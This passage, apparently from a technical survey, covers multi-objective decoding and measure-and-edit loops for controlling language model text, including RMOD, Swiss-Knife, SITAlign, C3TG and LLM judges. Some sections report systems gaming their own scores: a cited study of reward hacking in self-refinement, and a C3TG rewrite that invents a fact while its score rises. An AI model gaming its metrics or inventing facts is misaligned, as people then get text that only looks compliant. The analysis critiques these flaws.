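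The earlier reweighting rule is the special case in which each value is the log probability of meeting a goal and each $\lambda w_g$ is 1. The exponential of the sum is then Yang and Klein's product of probabilities. Lin and Riedl's exponents on story topics are the same kind of weight.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write each ending and the two objectives have equal weights. With $\lambda=2$, A and B each have a probability of 34% and C has 31%. With $\lambda=10$, C's probability drops to 23%, and it approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows further.

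### Why no weights select C

If accuracy has weight $w$, the weighted sums are $w$ for A, $1-w$ for B and 0.45 for C. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so C never has the highest sum. A user who gradually lowers the weight on accuracy would see the choice switch directly from A to B at 0.5.

On a graph of the two scores, the straight line from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5), and C lies just below it. A weighted sum can select a point only if no mixture of other points scores higher on both objectives. If C had scored 0.55 on both, any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55 would have selected it.

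*Harmony Harness* (2026), which concerns the software around AI agents, uses a standard alternative called the weighted Tchebycheff rule. The rule scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score and picks the option with the smallest. If the ideal is (1, 1) and the weights are equal, A and B each fall short by 1 on one objective, while C falls short by only 0.55, so the rule picks C. The rule is less reliable when a system has to discover the options by trial and error. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), it found several solutions that weighted sums missed, but it didn't find them all. The choice of rule matters only if the objectives conflict. On one benchmark in *Harmony Harness*, a single design was best on both objectives.

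### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding

Weights are also hard to set. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, describe methods that weigh fluency against constraints, and report that the outputs can still fall short after exhaustive tuning. The method of Son and colleagues, called RMOD, needs no weights from the user. It computes them at each block as if an opponent were choosing the least favourable ones:

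$$\max_\pi\min_w\;\lambda\sum_g w_gV_g(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

Here $V_g(\pi)$ is the average value on objective $g$ when the controller draws blocks from $\pi$. For any $\pi$, the opponent lowers the controller's score the most by putting all the weight on the objective with the lowest average. The controller therefore raises the lowest average, subject to a penalty for its distance from the base model.

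The expression is linear in $w$ and concave in $\pi$, so the maximum and minimum can change places without changing the answer. The inner problem is then the one solved above, and its best value is $\ln Z$. All that remains is to find the weights that make $Z$ smallest, a problem with only as many unknowns as there are objectives. RMOD starts from equal weights and repeats this update over the sampled candidates $z_k$:

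$$w_g\leftarrow w_g\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_k p(z_k)\,e^{\lambda V_w(z_k)}\,\lambda w_gV_g(z_k)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Objectives with high values lose weight fastest. For the three endings, equal weights are already the solution, so take 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for drama as a starting point, with $\lambda=2$ and $\eta=0.1$. The sum in the exponent is 2.41 for accuracy and 0.59 for drama. After one update, rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.66 and 0.34, and further updates bring them to 0.5 each.

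Son and colleagues prove that, at the exact solution, all objectives with nonzero weight have the same average value, and any objective with zero weight has a higher one. As $\lambda$ increases, the weights go from nearly equal to concentrated on the worst objective. RMOD recomputes the weights at every block, so they can change in the middle of an answer. In one answer with five objectives, truthfulness got much of the weight in the first two blocks, and safety, whose predicted score had stayed low, got some in the next two.

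### Good averages and good texts

If only the rewards mattered, the max-min solution for the three endings would be to write A half the time and B half the time. Accuracy and drama would then both average 0.5, more than C's 0.45, but every reader would get either a dull story or a false one. Choosing the single text with the highest minimum score selects C instead, because its minimum is 0.45 and the minimum for both A and B is 0.

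RMOD as implemented doesn't mix the endings either. To save time, it keeps the candidate with the highest weighted sum instead of sampling from the computed probabilities. With both weights at 0.5, A and B tie above C, so the output is always A or B. A one-sided block does less harm early in a text, because the weights can shift and later blocks can make up for it.

Research on planning with several objectives has long separated these two aims. One can average the scores and then apply the user's preferences to the averages, or apply the preferences to each outcome and then average the results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which the option with higher averages on both objectives is worth nothing to the user in any single run. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), averaging first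 makes sense when the benefit comes from many runs, while a commuter who must be on time needs every journey to succeed.

Someone who asks for one Adams story needs C, like the commuter. An editor who wants ten drafts to combine might prefer five of A and five of B, since these would include both a fully accurate ending and a fully dramatic one. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes another option, which is to apply the preferences at every step. This suits combinations that do harm as soon as they occur. For example, an insult in the second paragraph is a failure even if the rest of the text is polite.

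Choosing the block with the highest minimum predicted score can go wrong before the last block, because each value function predicts an average. A block that leads to A half the time and to B half the time has predicted values of 0.5 and 0.5, so it would beat a block that always leads to C. Training a single value function to predict the lower of each finished text's two scores would avoid this, giving the two blocks values of 0 and 0.45.

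### Tests of RMOD

The main test used gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model, on 1,024 prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. GPT-4o scored each answer on both. An answer won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the two scores for the base model's answer. The worst-case win rate is the share of answers that won.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | Seconds per 100 tokens |
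|---|---|---|
| RMOD, 16 candidates per block | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Equal weights, 16 candidates per block | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Best of 16 whole answers by helpfulness alone | 58.5% | 1.0 |
| Best of 16 whole answers by equal weights | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| Best of 16 whole answers by highest minimum | 52.6% | 1.0 |
| Model retrained on RMOD's answers | 57.9% | 0.32 |

Finding the weights adds only 4.5% to the time of ordinary blockwise control, but both methods take about ten times as long as the plain model's 0.32 seconds. RMOD's win rate is only about 1.5 percentage points higher than that of equal weights, which is about the standard error of each win rate with 1,024 prompts. The gap was clearer on the reward models that had supplied the training scores, where the worst-case reward was 1.27 for RMOD and 1.12 for equal weights.

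The highest-minimum rule, which picks C in the example, had the lowest win rate in the table even though the test measures the minimum. Its win rate reached 54.2% with 8 candidates but fell to 52.6% with 16. Son and colleagues attribute the fall to errors in the harmlessness reward model, since a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a text that the model scores too high. The win rate for selecting by harmlessness alone fell in the same way. The highest-minimum rule is vulnerable to such errors because it ranks each text only by its lower score.

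RMOD's gains don't all come from fairer weights. When the model was asked to name the ugliest part of its body, the equal-weight answer scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness, while RMOD's scored 1.41 and 1.15. RMOD's answer has the higher total, so an exact search with equal weights would have chosen it too. Similarly, in a test with four objectives that tend to rise together, RMOD averaged higher than equal weights on all four.

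Son and colleagues tested RMOD with up to ten objectives by generating one-sentence comments meant to support values such as autonomy, compassion and the right to life. RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights throughout, but the worst score fell for both methods as the number of values rose. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because adding a score to a list can't raise its minimum. Some values also seem harder to support than others. When the values were added in reverse order, the worst score with only two values was lower than in the original order.

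### Scores on different scales

Suppose the drama model had scored the same endings on a scale from 0 to 10. Equal weights would then give A a total of 0.5, B 5 and C 2.48. A would win only if accuracy had more than 91% of the weight. The max-min mixture would change to 91% A and 9% B.

In this case C still has the highest minimum, but adding a constant to one score can change that. If drama scores ran from −5 to −4, the minimums would be −5 for A, −4.55 for C and −4 for B, so the rule would choose B. Adding a constant doesn't change the choice under a weighted sum, because every candidate's total moves by the same amount.

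Reward models usually learn from comparisons between texts, which don't fix a scale or a zero point. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, prove that an objective's influence on a weighted ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores among the current candidates. Their system therefore rescales every objective within each batch:

$$\hat V_g(z_i)=\frac{V_g(z_i)-\text{mean of }V_g}{\text{standard deviation of }V_g}$$

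On either scale, A now gets 1.26 for accuracy and −1.18 for drama, B gets the reverse, and C gets −0.08 for both. With equal weights of 0.5, A and B each total 0.04 and C totals −0.08. C still can't win, because normalization changes which weights select each candidate but not which candidates can be selected.

In Swiss-Knife, a model with 3 billion parameters proposes seven candidate steps at a time. Three adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model score them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system then compares the candidates in pairs and draws one at random, favouring those that do well. Before normalization, the harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as the honesty scores, so equal weights would have given honesty about 9% of the influence instead of a third.

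| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Uncontrolled model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best of 7 whole answers | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |

The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the other three, which penalizes a low score on any of them. Karmakar and colleagues also ran the system without normalization on half the prompts. The balanced score fell from 0.741 to 0.524 and honesty from 0.660 to 0.414, while safety hardly changed, as expected from the differences in spread. The drops may have a second cause, because the change also removed the normalization that keeps the results of the paired comparisons from overwhelming the reward scores in the final draw.

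Swiss-Knife improved the answers overall, but even with normalization, the weights gave the user little control over what kind of answer they got. The honesty score was 0.649 when honesty had all the weight and 0.694 when it had none. Across seven settings, Swiss-Knife's balanced score varied by 0.028, about as much as that of the uncontrolled model (0.030), which ignores the weights. Swiss-Knife also wrote only 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the plain model.

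Normalizing within a batch can also exaggerate trivial differences. After normalization, accuracy scores of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 are as far apart as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would be, so an accuracy difference that no reader would notice can outweigh a large difference in drama.

### Rewards for single steps

A value function looks ahead to the finished text, while a process reward model in its basic form judges whether the latest step is sound. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, combine the two for mathematics. They complete the solution several times from each step $t$ and train the model to predict the average of

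$$r_t+\gamma^{\,n-t}z$$

where $r_t$ scores the step itself, $z$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount below 1. A valid step that leads nowhere gets credit only for $r_t$.

The controller samples several versions of the next step and keeps the one that scores highest on a chosen objective. The table shows how this affects accuracy and engagement. For mathematics, engagement means how engaging the explanation is, and for tutoring, how engaged a simulated student is.

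| Guided by | Mathematics: accuracy | Engagement | Tutoring: accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.685 | 0.513 | 0.640 | 0.338 |
| Accuracy of the step | 0.763 | 0.472 | 0.713 | 0.266 |
| Accuracy of the step and the outcome | 0.799 | 0.455 | not tested | not tested |
| Engagement | 0.701 | 0.719 | 0.651 | 0.466 |

Looking ahead to the outcome improved accuracy further. Guiding by accuracy lowered engagement in both settings, but guiding by engagement slightly raised accuracy. Shen and colleagues say that the unguided objectives stayed close to their original levels, but engagement in tutoring fell by about a fifth. On general questions, guiding by helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness raised all three, though reward models both guided the generation and graded the results.

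In mathematics, accuracy and engagement conflicted partly because the base model rarely generated explanations that were both accurate and engaging. When Shen and colleagues trained the model on both objectives and then guided it by accuracy, it scored 0.800 for accuracy and 0.855 for engagement, so such explanations are possible.

### Bids in place of fixed weights

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the objectives as players in a game over each token. Each player offers a bonus for every candidate token, up to its objective's weighted reward for that token, and the exponential rule turns the total bonuses into probabilities. Each bonus is subtracted from that player's payoff, which discourages larger bonuses than necessary.

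On helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, the method reached a hypervolume of 261, compared with 114 for the best alternative. Hypervolume measures the range of score combinations that a method's outputs match or beat. With humour as a third objective and a different base model, the method led by only 7.26 to 7.17. Chen and colleagues prove that the game's outcome maximizes the user's weighted sum minus penalties for departing from the base model. The method would therefore still not favour C over both A and B.

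### Minimum thresholds

A user may find it easier to say how much drama is enough than how much drama is worth in accuracy. SITAlign, the system in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), maximizes one objective and requires the others only to reach a minimum:

$$\max_\pi\;V_1(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)\quad\text{with}\quad V_g(\pi)\ge b_g\ \text{ for each other objective } g$$

The solution is again the base probability times an exponential:

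$$\pi(z)\propto p(z)\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\big(V_1(z)+\sum_{g\ge2}\mu_gV_g(z)\big)\Big)$$

The multipliers $\mu_g$ act as weights, but the controller computes them at every token from the thresholds $b_g$. A multiplier is zero when the text would meet its threshold anyway. Exact multipliers would take too long to compute, so SITAlign approximates them and can therefore miss a threshold slightly.

Thresholds are easier to interpret than weights. One harmlessness model gave scores from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless, so −12 is a reasonable minimum. Changing the reward's scale causes no problems as long as the threshold changes with it.

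On a safety dataset, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of a weighted method. The weighted method scored higher on harmlessness, so neither was better on both. The harmlessness requirement was also a modest 50% win-tie rate, which allows GPT-4 to judge half the answers less harmless than the baseline's.

SITAlign's thresholds apply to averages, so the problem with A and B returns. Suppose the Adams story needs a drama score of at least 0.4 and should otherwise be as accurate as possible. A mixture of 60% A and 40% B meets the threshold on average and has an accuracy of 0.6, but most of the stories have no drama. If every story has to meet the threshold, A is ruled out and C is the best choice because it is more accurate than B. A program can enforce this by checking each finished candidate against the threshold, but this works only if the drama score is reliable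 and the base model generates something like C.

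## Measuring and editing drafts until they meet a specification

If no candidate passes the thresholds, a controller can pick one and edit it. The controller then measures a complete text, so it doesn't have to predict how a partial one will end. *Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting* (2024) set out the general scheme, in which a model rewrites a text repeatedly until every measured attribute is within its target range. The main questions are how to decide whether to keep an edit, and how closely that decision matches what the user wants.

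### A loop for reading level

*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tampere University system that writes English reading passages at a requested difficulty. The language model only writes and edits the text, while ordinary code measures it, chooses the kind of edit, and decides whether to keep the result.

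The code computes four standard readability formulas, each of which estimates a US school grade from the lengths of words and sentences, and averages them:

$$g=\tfrac14(\text{FK}+\text{ARI}+\text{CLI}+\text{Fog})$$

These are the Flesch-Kincaid grade, the Automated Readability Index, the Coleman-Liau Index and the Gunning Fog index. The user picks one of five levels, and each level is a band of grades: 6–8, 8–10, 10–12, 12–14 or 14–20. For a band with centre $c$ and half-width $h$, the distance from the target is

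$$D=\frac{|g-c|}{h}$$

so a text is inside the band when $D$ is at most 1. If it is outside, the model replaces difficult or easy words, changes the structure of sentences, or does both. The code then checks how much of the source survives:

$$F=0.45R_e+0.35R_n+0.20R_k$$

where $R_e$, $R_n$ and $R_k$ are the shares of the source's names, numbers and main keywords that still appear. The code keeps an edit if $F$ is at least 0.72 (0.85 for some small edits) and the text has either entered the band or moved closer to its centre. Otherwise, it discards the edit and tries another kind. The loop stops when the text is in the band or after five rounds.

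Suppose the Adams story has to be at level 2, which has a centre of 9 and a half-width of 1. The draft contains 8 names, 5 numbers and 10 keywords. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Version | Grade $g$ | Distance $D$ | Names kept | Numbers kept | Keywords kept | Fidelity $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 12.4 | 3.4 | | | | |
| Round 1: long sentences split | 10.6 | 1.6 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0.98 |
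| Round 2: simpler words | 9.4 | 0.4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 0.87 |

The code keeps the first edit because it brings the text closer to the target band, and the second because it brings the text into the band. If the second edit had reached a grade of exactly 9 by deleting three names and three dates, its fidelity would have been about 0.60, so the code would have rejected it.

However, the second edit lost a number, which could have been the year of the reconciliation. The threshold is quite permissive, since a text that keeps every name and keyword reaches 0.72 with only one of its five numbers left. Even a threshold of 0.85 would let it lose two.

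### What the two tests compared

Zhou and colleagues ran two tasks. In the first, a model wrote passages from prompts, with no editing afterward (38 passages per model, 114 in total). In the second, the full loop adapted existing passages to a new level (80 per model, 240 in total).

| Model | In the band: prompt only | In the band: editing loop | Average edit rounds | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
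| gpt-5-mini | 31.6% | 92.5% | 1.78 | 0.92 |
| grok-4.1-fast | 21.1% | 98.8% | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| gemini-3-flash | 31.6% | not tested | | |
| deepseek-v3.2 | not tested | 95.0% | 1.68 | 0.92 |

The gap is too large to be chance, and it appears in both models that did both tasks. But the tasks differ in more than the loop. One started from a topic and the other from a finished passage, and some of those passages may already have been close to the target. A cleaner test would measure the same first drafts before and after editing.

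The prompts also seem to have been badly calibrated. On average, the passages were 1.7 to 3.2 grades too easy at levels 1 and 2, 5.5 to 6.7 grades too hard at level 3, and 8.6 to 11.6 grades too hard at levels 4 and 5. A better prompt might reduce an error this regular, though Zhou and colleagues conclude that the task needs feedback instead. They used the prompt to correct a similar bias in length. The models wrote too little at low levels, so the system asks for 420 words at level 1 when the user wants 300. They didn't try this for difficulty, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain requires a feedback loop.

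The loop was least accurate at the ends of the scale. At levels 2 to 4, the edited texts averaged within a quarter of a grade of the centre of the target band. At level 1 they were 0.66 to 1.02 grades harder than the centre, at or near the edge of the band, and at level 5 they were 1.61 to 2.12 grades harder, but within level 5's wider band. The stopping rule may contribute to this, since the loop stops editing a text that starts out too hard as soon as it crosses the band's upper edge. The loop used between 8,754 and 19,605 tokens per accepted text, depending on the model.

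### Length and altered facts

The system enforces length only when it first generates a passage. It accepts a draft between 90% and 120% of the requested length and otherwise generates another, which is why the "single-prompt" passages took about two calls each on average. Neither the rule for accepting edits nor the results for the editing task include length. Splitting sentences and replacing technical terms with explanations can lengthen a text, so a story that was the right length before editing may not be afterward. The success rates of 92.5% to 98.8% therefore measure reading level alone. Adding the length limits to the acceptance rule would take only a line or two of code, but more edits would then fail.

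The fidelity score measures whether words from the source are still there, so it can't detect a change in what the text says about them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "increased by 20 percent" becoming "decreased by 20 percent". Likewise, an edit saying that Jefferson wrote the first letter to Adams, when Adams wrote first, would score a perfect 1. Adding invented facts doesn't lower the score either. A controller could add one of the factual sensors described earlier, but these also make mistakes.

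The average of 0.92 to 0.93 shows that the loop mostly didn't reach its targets by deleting names and numbers, which is the easiest way to simplify a text. But the same average could also result from losing about a fifth of the numbers and nothing else.

### Optimizing the score that defines success

In the editing task, the loop edits a text until $g$ is in the band, and the evaluation then counts how often this succeeded. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result is "close to tautological" as a claim about difficulty. It does show that the model can carry out the edits, which wasn't guaranteed, since a few texts never reached the band, but not that anyone finds the edited texts easier to read.

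The Flesch-Kincaid formula shows how the two can come apart:

$$\text{FK}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

Splitting every 20-word sentence into two 10-word sentences lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade level by 3.9 if the words stay the same. But if a split separates a statement from its reason, such as "Adams wrote first" from why he wrote, the text may become harder to follow even though its score improves.

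A better readability score may not mean that a text is easier to read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared changes in readability scores with changes in how easily people read original and simplified versions of the same texts. The correlations were low and often not statistically significant, both for traditional formulas and for scores from language models.

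*Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles* describes a Spanish system that maximizes such a score instead of aiming for a target range. Calleja, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) entered it in a competition to rewrite documents in plain language and in Easy Read, a simpler form for people with reading difficulties. A model revised each draft five times, and the system kept a revision if it raised the average of two scores, one for similarity to the source and one for readability. The readability score was an index that the competition also used for grading, on which higher means easier.

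| Readability index | Source | Human version | First automatic draft | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 55.7 | 60.9 | 65.4 | 72.3 |
| Easy Read | 53.4 | 60.3 | 70.3 | 75.1 |

The human editors raised the index by 5 to 7 points, and the system raised it by 17 to 22. The system's first drafts were already above the human level, and editing raised them further. Each task had two kinds of first draft, and in three of the four cases editing reduced the overlap in wording with the human versions. The system still came first in plain language and second in Easy Read on the average of the official scores. A target band around the human level would have prevented the overshoot, but the index would still measure only word and sentence length.

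### C3TG: one energy for many attributes

The Tampere system adjusts one number and protects the content with a separate check. *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) combines many attributes in one score. It covers 17 attributes, including joy, fear, humour, a professional tone and the theme of courage, and also controls toxicity. The user requests a strength from 0 to 1 for each attribute wanted.

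The system first writes a draft with several copies of Llama 2, each fine-tuned for a different attribute. If $Q_i(x)$ is the probability that copy $i$ gives to token $x$, the combined probability is

$$P(x)\;\propto\;\prod_i Q_i(x)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the importance of attribute $i$ and $\Lambda$ is the sum of these weights. This is a weighted geometric mean, so a token that one copy considers very unlikely will rarely appear.

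A model then rewrites the draft. Small classifiers score the text on every attribute, and the system combines their scores into an energy, where lower is better:

$$E(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,|C_i(x)-T_i|+\sum_j\beta_j\,|C_j(x)-C_j(x_{\text{prev}})|$$

Here $C_i(x)$ is the score for attribute $i$, $T_i$ is its target, and $x_{\text{prev}}$ is the text before the rewrite. The first sum measures the distance from the targets. The second penalizes changes in attributes that the current rewrite isn't supposed to affect. The weight $\beta_j$ is larger for attributes whose scores are strongly correlated with the one being adjusted, and is at most 0.3.

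A language model writes an instruction to close the largest gaps between the draft and the specification, for example by raising joy and humour while keeping the theme of courage. The system keeps a rewrite only if it lowers the energy. Finding such a rewrite takes about four attempts per round, and the system runs up to three rounds.

### A request for fear and joy

To test a conflicting pair, Li and colleagues asked for stories with fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0. Suppose a rewrite raises joy from 0.5 to 0.8 but makes the story less frightening. With all weights $\alpha$ equal to 1, the gain in joy lowers the energy by 0.3. Without the second sum, the system would accept any loss of fear smaller than 0.3. If fear has the maximum $\beta$ of 0.3, each unit of lost fear raises the energy by 1.3, so the largest acceptable loss is about 0.23. The penalty limits how much of one attribute the system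 can trade for another, but it still allows some trading, unlike a rule that gives each attribute its own window.

The table compares C3TG with a single rewriting prompt and with Model Arithmetic, which combines several models' outputs during decoding. "Miss" is the average distance from the targets, and "drift" is the average change in attributes that were supposed to stay the same. Romance and love usually occur together.

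| Method | Fear and joy: miss | Drift | Romance and love: miss | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3TG | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Single prompt | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Model Arithmetic | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

C3TG did best and handled the conflicting pair almost as well as the compatible one. Fear and joy are less contradictory than they sound, since a story's hero can be afraid in one sentence and rescued in the next. The prompt was also at a disadvantage because it was tried only once, while C3TG made about a dozen attempts, and because the version that Li and colleagues print leaves out politeness, one of the attributes with a target.

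In the main test on short stories, C3TG's attribute accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 89.5% for prompting. Its advantage was clearer in fluency and toxicity. Human judges rated its fluency 4.53 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for prompting, and its toxicity score was 0.12, compared with 0.29. On longer stories, the judges rated its attribute control at 3.65, slightly below Model Arithmetic's 3.77.

Much of C3TG's accuracy on short stories comes from rewriting. First drafts reached 65.2%, and one, two and three rounds of rewriting raised this to 74.2%, 85.6% and 90.4%. Without the penalty on unintended changes, final accuracy was 78.5%. But a plain prompt did much better than C3TG's first drafts, so the rewriting was partly compensating for weak drafts. None of the versions tested applied rewriting to the stories from the plain prompt.

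### Can the energy be trusted?

Li and colleagues argue, correctly, that the energy must converge, because it falls with every accepted rewrite and can't go below zero. But it may converge well above their success threshold of 0.025. After three rounds, the average energy had fallen from 1.00 to 0.18. If no draft meets the threshold, the system returns the text with the lowest energy it has found.

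The energy can also fall without any progress. In Li and colleagues' worked example, the first rewrite has an energy of 1.225, of which 1.00 is distance from the targets and 0.225 is the penalty for changes. If the model then returned the same text, the penalty would be zero and the energy would drop to 1.00, which the rule would count as an improvement. In the example itself, the distance from the targets did fall, from 1.00 to 0.68 and then 0.45. But the last version is marked as having achieved all four requested scores, so the remaining 0.45 must come from something the example doesn't list.

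C3TG probably also optimizes the score used to evaluate it. Li and colleagues measure accuracy with trained classifiers and don't mention using separate ones for evaluation. The human ratings are therefore important, though they cover overall attribute control, not the fear and joy test specifically.

Nothing in the energy protects the facts of the story. In another example, a man's account of his cat being sick on the bed has a target score of 0.6 for knowledge. The first draft scores 0.10. The model adds a "fun fact" that most cats recover from an upset stomach in about twenty minutes, changes this to half an hour in the next round, and then returns to twenty minutes. The knowledge score rises to 0.58, although the source contains no such fact. The final version also drops the man's statement that he is disabled. The Tampere check might have detected the missing words, but it would have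 accepted the invented fact.

### Code or a model as the judge

Code gives the same verdict every time it checks the same text, but a language model doesn't always do so, even at temperature 0, the setting that always favours the most probable token. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at this setting and gave inconsistent verdicts on 20% of the pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used a higher temperature and found that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with other judges 76% of the time. In an editing loop, a rejected draft might therefore pass on a second reading without any change.

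*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can check requirements one at a time. Annotators labelled 653 requirements as met, partly met or not met, and eleven judge configurations agreed with them 77% to 86% of the time. A judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85%, because 555 of the requirements were met. Unlike such a judge, the tested judges found some failures, but they tended to pass requirements that were only partly met. A controller that relied on one of them would often stop editing too early. The strongest judges were models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

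A program that can inspect the relevant facts directly is usually more accurate than a model judging the same output. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests AI agents on computer tasks, hand-written checks agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model that read the agent's actions and looked at screenshots agreed with them on 95.

A model's score may also barely change when its review mentions an error. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) put five wrong numbers into research papers and had language models review them. More than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Keeping whichever revision scored highest would therefore have done little to get those numbers corrected.

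The researchers instead use a short program for each number to recalculate it from the raw data. They planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and asked a model to revise the papers with different checks in place.

| Check | Planted errors left per paper | Writer's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Program that the writer may run | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Audit by a larger model at the end | 0.12 | 14.0 |
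| Program runs after every edit and reports errors | 0 | 8.7 |
| Program blocks edits that contain errors | 0 | 19.9 |

The same program was almost useless when the writer had to remember to run it, but removed every error when it ran automatically. Blocking edits, as the Tampere system does, worked no better than reporting the errors and took more than twice as many turns. The test favoured the program because every planted error already had a correct calculation attached. On numbers that models had written themselves, the programs caught 14 of the 16 errors that people found, an audit by a model caught 12, and together they caught all 16. The programs missed errors where the calculation was correct but measured something slightly different from what the sentence meant, such as all 14 data series instead of the 12 distinct ones.

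The same weakness is more serious for reading level, because readability formulas give exact scores but miss much of what makes a text difficult. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models often assess readability better than the formulas do. But using a language model as the judge would bring back the inconsistent verdicts, and a writer can also learn to exploit its scoring. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), the same model revised essays and scored them, and its scores drifted away from those of human readers who used the same criteria.

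A controller can use code to check some requirements and a model to judge others. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, have a model split an instruction into requirements and decide which ones code can check. The model writes a program for each of those and answers a short question about each of the rest, which need judgement. A logic solver then combines the results. On a benchmark of 820 cases, this method beat asking a model for a single verdict. It also shows which requirement failed, so the writer knows what to fix. For the Adams story, code would check the length, the reading level and the names, and a model would judge whether the reconciliation is convincing. But a model still decides what the requirements are, and if it misreads one, the program will give the same wrong verdict every time.

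## Whether all the requirements can be met at once

A controller can measure every requirement correctly and still fail to meet them all. Whether trying again would help depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No text meets the requirements | The Adams story must avoid the letter "e", but "Jefferson" contains it | Changing the request |
| Such a text exists, but the controller can't reach it | Two closely aligned probes need a longer push than the controller may apply | A different actuator |
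| The controller can reach it, but it is too far from what the base model would write | The story may not contain the word "the" | A looser limit on the changes, or another base model |
| The text usually meets each requirement, but rarely all of them | Ten independent requirements, each with a 90% success rate, succeed together 35% of the time | More reliable control of each one, or separate repairs |

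Banning "the" is easy in one sense, because a mask can remove it from every story. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of 300 words has a 5% chance of being "the". The base model would then avoid the word throughout in a share $P$ of about one story in five million. If a controller makes a share $q$ of its stories comply, its KL divergence from the base model is at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{P}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-P}.$$

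For $q=1$ this is 15.4, compared with 1.05 for the sombre scene. If the user limits the divergence to 10, no method can make more than about 69% of the stories comply.

These causes are hard to tell apart, even after reading a hundred failed drafts. An exact automaton detects contradictions between rules about words, but only experiments can show whether a given set of prompts will ever produce, say, a very informal story.

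### Reachable and controllable sets

In January 2026, a group that included two of LiSeCo's developers published a method for such experiments in *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026). The paper treats a conversation as a control loop in which the user's messages are the interventions. The reachable set contains every value of the measured property that some permitted sequence of messages can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening or, in the paper's version, from at least 90% of openings.

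Their method estimates these sets by sampling, without looking inside the model. It divides the property's range into $N$ bins, runs $m$ conversations with randomly chosen requests, and records which bins the answers land in. If a bin has a probability of at least $p$, the chance that all $m$ answers miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one such bin is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, one needs

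$$m\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

and at least $N$ conversations in any case. With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, 104 conversations are enough. In a check on Gemma3-4B, a small open model, about 40 would have done, so the formula was cautious by a factor of about 2.5.

To find the controllable set, the method repeats this from many openings and keeps only the values reached from all of them. With the paper's settings, this takes about 60 openings with just over 200 conversations each.

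The guarantee has two limits. A value outside the reachable set may still be reachable with a message that random requests rarely or never include. The method is also better at confirming control than at ruling it out. A value reachable from 95% of openings should count as controllable, but it has only about a 5% chance of being kept after 60 openings, because it must be reachable from all of them. Cheng and colleagues say that their estimate never omits a controllable value, but this holds only for values reachable from every opening. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a version that keeps values reached from at least 90% of the sampled openings, which is closer to the definition.

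### What small models could reach

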